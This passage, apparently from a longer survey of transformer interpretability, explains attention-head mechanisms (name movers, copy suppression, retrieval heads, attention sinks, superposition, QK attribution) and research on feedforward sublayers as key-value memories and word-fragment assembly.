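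The circuit also omits the feedforward sublayers, which Wang and colleagues left intact. Removing any one sublayer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these together made the model unable to do the task. The attention heads account for how the name reaches the output, but the model also needs feedforward computation that nobody had explained.

The circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that repeating both names would cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%.

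### Does the name circuit carry over to other models?

The kinds of head in the circuit recur, at least in similar models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the circuit in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. Name movers and the other main kinds appeared at each scale, and the overall procedure stayed much the same. The individual heads doing each job could change during training, and larger models used larger circuits, so a description of the procedure generalizes better than a list of heads.

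There is less evidence for other families. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads affected the output directly, but some of those heads did not attend to either name. *Test, then Route* (2026) located ten heads in Gemma 3 4B that carry the difference between the names to the last token. Three of them also carry answers when the model follows an if-then rule in the prompt, so the label "name mover" is probably too narrow for some of these heads.

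Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured how many heads must be removed to destroy 80% of the ability. Three Pythia models needed between two and five ablations, while three Qwen2.5 models needed only one each. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, a design in Qwen2.5 in which several query heads share keys and values. The contrast also appeared on repeated random sequences, where the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 ablations and the Qwen models needed between two and six.

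This comparison does not show that the Qwen models use the same kinds of head as GPT-2. The counts are hard to compare because each set of keys and values in the Qwen models serves six or seven query heads, so disabling one set affects all of them. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in their training data and methods. In the larger two Qwen models, the decisive head for the name task was in the first layer, and removing first-layer attention also destroyed factual recall. This could mean the ablation damages the input to almost everything that follows. Venkatesh's control, removing a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule that out.

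### Copy suppression

Negative name movers look harmful on the name task because they lower the right answer's logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained this in *Copy Suppression* by studying one of these heads, L10H7 in GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text. They found that it stops the model from repeating words too readily.

In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. L10H7 detects that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head reduces the model's loss overall, but it makes the prediction worse when the correct next word is a repeated one.

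The head's weights fit this description. For 96% of the vocabulary, a query computed from a token's output direction matches that same token's key better than any other. When the head attends to a token, its OV circuit lowers that token's logit, and for 85% of the vocabulary this is among the ten largest reductions.

Their main experiment removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowered the token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

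Effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept / divergence with the head mean-ablated)

The result was 76.9%. This is unusually strong evidence for a head's function because it covers ordinary text and quantifies how much remains unexplained. McDougall and colleagues do not explain why the head acts more strongly in some contexts than in others.

Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia models improve performance on the name task. Both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the name that appears twice, which is the wrong answer.

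### Retrieval heads

In a long document, the answer to a question may be a single sentence among tens of thousands of tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that retrieve it. They hid an unrelated sentence, the "needle", in a long text, such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, and asked a question that only the needle could answer.

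A head scores a hit when the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model is producing. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens on which it scores a hit, so nine hits on a ten-token needle give a score of 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests for each model. In every model they examined, from four families, only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Fine-tuned versions of a model had largely the same retrieval heads as the original.

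A high score shows only that a head attended to the right token at the right time, so the researchers also disabled heads by masking them. Masking the top 50, about 5% of the total, brought every model they tested below 50 on the needle task, while masking random other heads lowered scores far less. The models still wrote fluently, but they left out details or invented answers. Masking the top heads also hurt question answering on recent news articles and step-by-step reasoning, where a model has to refer back to what it has written. It made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

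Retrieval heads are good evidence that attention moves specific information across long distances. Like induction heads, they copy earlier text, but a question rarely repeats the words just before its answer. Retrieval heads must therefore find their target by something other than matching repeated words, and the retrieval score does not show what that is.

### Attention sinks

Wu and colleagues found that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the text. Induction heads also attend mostly to the first token when there is no match. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts this much attention despite having little relevant meaning.

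A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. It can still keep its output small by attending mostly to a token with a small value vector. Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and spreads the rest over tokens whose value vectors have length 1. The weighted average then has length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145, compared with 1 if the head attended fully to an ordinary token. The first token is convenient for this because every later position can attend to it.

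*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually small value vectors. Its key vectors are also small, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token still gets a high attention score.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that starts the text. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the starting token has the smallest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

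Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks on the starting token are useful because too much attention between other positions would blend their vectors until they became hard to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other positions. The change spread much further when they removed the starting token. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and common in those trained on longer texts, which is expected if longer texts carry a greater risk of blending.

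If sinks let a head do nothing, then giving heads another way to do nothing should make them disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, provided one by multiplying each head's result by a gate:

Gated result = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the weighted average of the values, X is the residual stream at the current position after normalisation, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 almost entirely removes the head's output at that position, wherever the head attends. The researchers trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.

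| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Fixed, whatever the input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

Sinks nearly vanished only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the current position, and it could close almost completely. The model in the last row had a separate gate for each head but no way to switch a head off, and its sinks remained. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also found that gates had to depend on the current context to remove sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink for certain tasks in which a head should act only after a trigger. Replacing the softmax with a function that can give every token zero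 weight removed the sinks.

This strongly supports the view that sinks let heads do nothing, but newer models complicate it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Qiu and colleagues' evidence covers softmax attention and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, while some current models use a different kind of attention and handle longer texts. DeepSeek V4 has a built-in parameter that can absorb unneeded attention, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that its first token can still receive a lot. Sinks may have a second function in some models. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites an argument that the first token holds global information that affects the output.

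### How many heads matter?

Researchers noticed that many heads seemed dispensable before they knew what most of them did. In 2019 Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality. They trained the model further while removing heads, so the remaining ones could adapt. In the same year Michel and colleagues removed heads without retraining, and could take out about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance noticeably dropped.

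Attention sinks are one possible explanation for why so many heads can be removed. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads in three Llama 3.1 models that put at least 80% of their attention on the first token, on average over a set of prompts. The share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. The largest model has 16,128 heads, so about 3,500 fall below that threshold, compared with about 550 in the smallest. The larger models therefore have a smaller share of active heads but many more of them in total.

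A head that usually attends to the first token may still matter. Gemma's apostrophe head would seem inactive on any text without apostrophes, and a test that averages over many texts would rate its importance as low. About one head in twenty is a retrieval head. Removing these heads barely affects a model's answers to questions it can answer from memory, but without them it can't reliably find a sentence in a long document.

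## Why are many attention heads hard to describe?

Induction heads, name movers and retrieval heads are unusual because researchers can state what they do in a sentence. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 small that failed for more than 90% of them. Some heads do several unrelated things. Others may share a function with neighbouring heads, so that none of them makes sense alone. A head may also do one thing that is too abstract to recognize from the words it attends to.

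### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for viewing one head's behaviour across a broad sample of text, whereas most earlier work had looked at a single task. They used it on four heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and explained the first almost fully and the last only in part.

The first is an induction head that doesn't require an exact match. In one poem, it attends from the end of the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The strongest feature on the query side represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the strongest on the key side represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head therefore matches on rhyme. It then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, so only its QK circuit is unusual. Other heads in the model match words across languages,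 pair opposites, or connect "aunt" with "uncle". The standard score for finding induction heads measures only matching on exact repeats.

The second head is in an early layer. Researchers already knew that it attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. It also does two unrelated things. When the tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from "776" to "1". In long words, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret". Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to check whether these behaviours also look different inside the head. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which makes it a clear example of a polysemantic head.

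The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the features involved suggested that the head would treat them all alike. But when the researchers tested each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed this cutoff, and the researchers do not explain it.

The third head, in a middle layer, was known for its role in multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the option that the model has marked as correct and copies that option's label. Yet none of the texts that activate it most strongly contain a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues saw a similar arrangement in a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. The key side carried features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and the query side carried features for being about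 to produce such content. The features differed in each case, and the principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

To find out whether the answer-selection head treats these cases alike, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that landed nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other kinds of text. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, and the head's key weights bring them close together. When they ran the same test on the second head's year behaviour, they found only features about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, finding content the model is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on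 every text.

### A head that avoids members of the same set

The fourth head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, but the pairings look odd. It attends from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", Kidd's best-known team. In a sentence that mentions two footballers, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends less between things that belong together. They generated 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, although one of them is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

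The head's query and key matrices produce this behavior. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.17. The matrices reverse this. After the researchers subtracted the average query and the average key, a country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. A negative similarity lowers the attention score, so the head attends most to the foreign city because it lowers the scores of the other four and leaves the foreign city's score almost unchanged.

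On ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region. The 98% result shows that the mechanism is real, but the head also does other things.

One example shows why attention maps can mislead. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". That word has no connection with any country, but a head in an earlier layer had attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written a feature for Zambia into the residual stream at the position of "a". The later head was again linking a country to something from a different country.

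The researchers tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other place names. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. The head was responding to what an earlier layer had written at "a", so anyone who saw only the attention map would think the head had linked a country to an indefinite article.

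### Do several heads share one function?

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that several heads jointly carry out one function while each also takes part in others. Suppose head A puts half its attention on a name and half on a comma, while head B puts half on the same comma and half on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. If the heads write what they read along the same direction but with opposite signs, the comma's contributions cancel. Together the heads then read only the name, but neither head's attention pattern shows this on its own.

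A polysemantic head is not in itself evidence of superposition. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so if it has several meanings, later parts of the model need other neurons to determine which one applies. A head's output can vary in many dimensions, so the head can write each behaviour in a different direction, and later parts can distinguish the behaviours using that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues do not know whether their line-width head is also in superposition.

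In 2025 Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested the hypothesis on an 18-layer model. Their main tool was the multi-token transcoder, a network that imitates an attention sublayer with 100,000 learned features. It computes each feature's activation at every source position, moves it to other positions and writes the result to the stream there. To move a feature, it mixes the attention patterns of the original heads:

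activationᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₕ cₕ αʰᵢⱼ) zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the feature's activation at position j, αʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight of head h from position i to position j, and cₕ is a learned number that measures how much the feature relies on that head. Some of the resulting features were easy to interpret, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

The researchers also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features as the unrestricted version. Its features were also harder to interpret, because they more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Any restriction is expected to reduce performance somewhat, so the drop in interpretability is stronger evidence. Jermyn and colleagues call the comparison moderate evidence for attention superposition.

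Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether functions extend across layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layer 4, another on those of layer 10, and a third on both sets joined. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They consider this significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. But they had chosen these layers because both contained clear induction heads, and two layers with less similar functions might share fewer features.

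They asked readers to treat all of these results as preliminary, like findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter for any given text. In one attention sublayer, they found that a single query piece and a single key piece together make most of the heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention in every head where it had been strong. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, which could explain why the model uses several of them, though the researchers call this evidence weak.

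Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the word "superposition" because they reserve it for a sublayer that performs more computations than the number of heads it uses for them, which this one might not do. Luger and colleagues instead require a function that is hard to recognize in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together, and they know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. The recent-token function wouldn't qualify, because one of its heads puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token and is recognizable by itself as a previous-token head. The evidence that heads share functions is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for superposition in the stricter sense is still indirect.

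### Why a head attends where it does

Multi-token transcoders show what information moves and where it goes, but they reuse the original heads' attention patterns and so cannot explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues say the core remaining problem is how these patterns form. In a multiple-choice question, for example, copying an answer's letter is easy, and the hard part is choosing which answer to attend to.

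A head's attention pattern is also harder to analyse than its output because of how each is computed. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head applies one linear map to each position it reads. An attention score depends on two positions at once, so if each has 100 active features, 10,000 pairs of features could contribute to the score. The softmax then makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other positions as well.

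Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, list those pairs, a method called QK attribution. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual vector at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error. Let the query position have features fᵢ with activations aᵢ, and the key position features gⱼ with activations bⱼ. Because the score is linear in each of the two vectors, it splits into one term for each pair:

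score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ QKᵀ gⱼᵀ) / √m + terms with a bias or an error

In one example, a text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later reaches the words "Aunt Mary", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features help the relevant heads attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the query interacts with the same feature in the key. The table shows how such a score is calculated, using invented activations and weights.

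| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" (activation 2) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activation 3) | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (activation 2) | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

The four terms add up to 4.4. If the bias terms add another 0.6 and there is no error, the score for "Sue" is 5. Suppose the only other position that matters is the first token, with a score of 3. The softmax then gives "Sue" a weight of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Without the "token after 'Mary'" feature, the score falls to 1.8 and the weight to 0.23.

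QK attribution explains a token's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. In the same example, if the first token had a score of 6, the weight on "Sue" would be only 0.27, although every entry in the table would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for the other positions too, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

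Interventions show that the pairs it finds can affect the model's answer. In a simpler text about an Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input to the QK circuits of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the change.

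The method also revealed heads that check whether a statement is true. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they don't. Banana and yellow features together raise the scores of the first set and lower those of the second, while banana and red features do the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues replaced the yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear sign of this. The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. In these cases the QK circuit does the comparison, so choosing where to attend is a large part of the computation.

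The errors left by the sparse autoencoders can also hide parts of the explanation. Kamath and colleagues traced a multiple-choice answer back to a "correct answer" feature on the right option, but error terms obscured how the model determined that the option was correct. In models that rotate queries and keys by position, the score also depends on the distance between the tokens, which the feature activations do not include. Finally, a list of pairs for one text may not reveal the head's general rule. For example, the pairs for individual years did not show that the line-width head stops at 1986.

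Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn features for attention patterns directly. They let each query feature interact with only one matching key feature, which would replace thousands of possible pairs with a short list. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and some were quite specific, such as one for repeated surnames. But the reconstructed patterns did not match the originals well unless many features were active at once. The researchers suspect that features with one query direction and one key direction cannot represent how attention patterns form.

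### Splitting a head by its singular vectors

If a head is too large a unit, one option is to divide its matrices mathematically. Singular value decomposition writes the QK circuit as a sum of simple terms:

QKᵀ = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term multiplies the query vector's component along a direction uₖ by the key vector's component along a direction vₖ, then scales the product by the singular value σₖ. The directions uₖ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the vₖ. For a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, −1), the first term multiplies the two vectors' first coordinates and scales the product by 2. The second term multiplies their second coordinates, scales the product by 1 and flips the sign. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms, far fewer than the number of possible feature pairs. The OV circuit can be split in the same way.

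In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for separate functions inside the heads and feedforward sublayers of GPT-2 small. They trained a mask that turns each direction within these components up or down, with a training objective that favors using few directions. With about 9% of the directions kept, the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task fell from 0.79 to 0.70. They then examined single directions in one of the name-mover heads. One direction separates names from actions, with average values of 3.52 for words such as "Mary" and −4.44 for words such as "went". Another responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. A third has a value 20 to 25 times as large at the first token of the text as elsewhere.

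These directions seem to do different things, but their names are the researchers' interpretations. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes, and that they assumed, without formal justification, that singular directions match functions. The small set of directions also works less well on some tasks. The masked version's exact-match score was 0.77 on the indirect-object task but only 0.33 when the model had to continue a prompt with a larger number. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a similar mixture in a head that might look like a "Halloween head" based on a single pair of singular vectors, although other vectors in the same head track position.

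Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why the method should work. They trained a small network with one head that had to attend whenever the query contained a certain feature and the key contained another. After training, the head's strongest singular vectors pointed along those two features, and they proved that this should happen under fairly general conditions. With several pairs of features, training also made the features nearly perpendicular, so each pair could have its own singular vectors.

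Nobody knows a real model's true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough for the heads in the name circuit. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the effect, so a few large singular values alone do not explain it. But the prompts were all of one kind, and a head that needs few directions on these prompts may use different ones on other text.

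The main limit of singular vectors is that a head 64 dimensions wide has at most 64 perpendicular pairs of them, so if more than 64 features matter to the head, some must share directions. When this happened in Franco and colleagues' small network, most singular vectors still matched features, but some features overlapped. We don't yet know what happens in real heads. Singular vectors also describe one head at a time, so they cannot by themselves reveal a function that several heads share.

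In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from a feature chosen in advance. They collect pairs of queries and keys in which the feature matches, such as a question about fruit and a fruit in a list, and similar pairs in which it doesn't. They average the products of queries and keys in each group, subtract one average from the other, and apply singular value decomposition to the difference. This gives one or more directions in which the head compares that feature. In small trained heads, swapping two tokens' coordinates along the directions for both features involved moved all the attention from one token to the other. The method cannot discover a feature that nobody thought to test, and Lee and colleagues found that features blur together when they need more dimensions than the head has.

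### Replacing heads with many smaller ones

Low-rank sparse attention, a method from He and colleagues, is designed to find both functions within single heads and functions spread across several. It replaces a whole attention sublayer with thousands of small heads trained to reproduce the sublayer's output. Each small head reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token.

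Some of the small heads perform narrower versions of known functions. One continues a repeated sequence only when the next word is "you", and it draws about equally on two of the original induction heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, three small heads fetch the first number in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

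In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads contribute to each small head by counting the fewest needed to account for 90% of its output. About half of the small heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two and the rest from three or more. This fits the idea that heads share functions, but the figures depend on how the replacement happened to divide the computation among its small heads.

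The replacement explains attention patterns less well than outputs. Each group of 64 small heads in Pythia-160M shares one QK circuit as wide as an original head's, because performance dropped sharply with narrower ones. Heads that share a pattern may not be independent functions, and the shared circuit is as hard to read as the original head's. Most of the small heads were inactive. The method also treats each layer separately, and in early attempts He and colleagues failed to find small heads that work together across layers, as induction and previous-token heads do.

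Luger and colleagues raise a further objection, which also applies to multi-token transcoders. A small head that writes only one direction cannot copy whatever token it finds, so these methods must split general copying into many specific functions. The list published by He and colleagues has separate small heads for induction on surnames, on abbreviations and in Italian. These could be separate functions in the model, or the method could have created the divisions. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size for such functions by grouping features that use the same mixture of heads. They found a smooth range from small groups to large ones, which gives no reason to prefer one direction per function.

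Luger and colleagues suggest a simpler test for future methods. A method should be able to split a head like the line-width one into three, one each for years, long words and line breaks, that together reproduce the original head's output.

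## What does a feedforward sublayer do?

In the most influential account of feedforward sublayers, their weights act as a memory. This account is based on a way of rewriting the sublayer's formula and on two studies of older language models. Experiments on word fragments and arithmetic have since found that feedforward sublayers do things that are poorly described as looking up stored entries.

### The sublayer as a key-value memory

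A key-value memory is a list of pairs. It compares an input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, in which the best matches count most. A feedforward sublayer has a similar form. Write kᵢ for the direction that neuron i responds to (column i of W₁), vᵢ for the direction it writes (row i of W₂) and f for the activation function. Without its biases, the sublayer computes

Feedforward(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

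The first weight matrix therefore holds the keys, and the second holds the values. A neuron's activation measures how well the input matches that neuron's key.

An attention head also sums values weighted by how well a query matches their keys, but it computes its keys and values from the current text, while a feedforward sublayer's are trained weights that stay the same for every text. The sublayer's activations also don't have to add up to 1, so many neurons can be strongly active at once, or none. Vaswani and colleagues had already pointed out the resemblance, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) apply the same key-value interpretation to the gated sublayers in current models, where each activation depends on the product of two matches instead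 of on a single match.

Suppose the stream is two numbers wide, the input is x = (2, 1), and the sublayer has three neurons that set negative matches to zero.

| Neuron | Key | x · key | Activation | Value | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The sublayer's output is (2, 3). If the unembedding vectors are (4, 0) for "tea", (0, 4) for "bread" and (3, 3) for "breakfast", neuron 1 adds 8 to the logit of "tea" and 6 to that of "breakfast". Neuron 2 adds 12 to the logit of "bread" and 9 to that of "breakfast". The totals are 8 for "tea", 12 for "bread" and 15 for "breakfast", so the sublayer raises the logit of "breakfast" the most, although neither active neuron does so on its own.

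### Patterns in the keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained keys match patterns that people can recognize. Their model, trained on Wikipedia articles, had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They picked ten neurons per layer at random and ran the model on its training sentences, stopping after each word in turn. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25.

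The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow. For example, one first-layer neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to text about television shows. Removing the last word changed activations less in the upper layers, which is consistent with this difference. But only one student examined each neuron, and the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may not represent what it does at ordinary activations.

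The evidence that values store the matching continuation was weaker. Geva and colleagues compared the token each value vector favoured most with the word that followed in the example that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate then rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The test is strict, because several words can follow the same pattern, but the results give little support to the idea that a typical neuron stores one pattern and its next word.

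The neurons also worked in large groups, with 10 to 50% of a sublayer's neurons active at a time on new text. In at least 68% of cases, the sublayer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron, as with "breakfast" in the example. Many of the exceptions involved very common words such as "the" or texts shorter than five tokens, so single neurons may store some simple predictions.

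A second study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a value vector promotes a concept rather than one particular word. Annotators looked for themes among the 30 tokens that each vector promoted most. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens fit a theme, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. People evidently find some themes in random lists, but the share of tokens that fit a theme was more than twice as high for the real vectors.

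The second study found that feedforward sublayers mostly promote other candidates for the next word rather than suppress the leading one, as the first study had suggested they might. In a larger version of GPT-2, Geva and colleagues examined the ten neurons that contributed most to each sublayer's output. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, the largest push towards it averaged 8.5 and the largest push against it −4.9. When a token lost first place, the pushes nearly balanced, at 4.0 and −3.6, so it lost mainly because others overtook it. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly suppressed the leading token. McGrath and colleagues later saw the same kind of suppression in late feedforward sublayers.

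These results describe which words value vectors promote, but in one experiment researchers also used the vectors to change GPT-2's behaviour. They chose ten neurons whose value vectors promoted harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the neurons' activations at a high level. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Value vectors can therefore steer the output in the direction their top tokens suggest.

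### Building words from fragments

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the model has to work out the whole word from them. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 7B does this. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, split them in two, and used the intact word as the reference. They scored each split by the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the vector at the second piece and the vector for the intact word. The split "fo" + "lder" scores 0.94, so the model recovers "folder", but "fo" + "od" scores only 0.51.

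Busigin and Pinter paired each successful split with a failed one that shared either its first or its last piece. They then copied one sublayer's output at the second piece from the successful run into the failed run, and measured how far this moved the failed run towards the successful word, from 0% (no effect) to 100% (the failed run represents that word as well as the successful run did). They number layers from 0, so layer 1 is the model's second layer.

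| Shared piece | Example | Attention patch, layer 1 | Feedforward patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "fo" + "lder" into "fo" + "od" | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |
| Last | "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" | 53% | 28% (layer 2, the highest) |

When the two runs share the first piece, attention reads the same "fo" in both and writes nearly the same vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Copying that vector can change very little, so the 1% does not mean that attention is unimportant. This comparison isolates what the feedforward sublayer does when only the second piece differs. When the runs share the last piece, the second position starts out identical in both, and only attention can bring in the difference between "po" and "err".

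The 53% for the feedforward patch does not by itself prove that this sublayer joins the pieces, because the copied output may also carry information about "lder" that later layers combine with "fo". Two other results make joining more likely. The three attention heads that carry most of the signal write vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the intact word's embedding, so attention does not produce a finished word. Setting the layer 1 feedforward output to zero in successful runs also lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.78, although removing the layer 0 output lowered it by a similar amount.

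Both stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but the number of layers involved varied. Their method works only on words that have a single-token form, so it can't show whether models build rare names and technical terms the same way.

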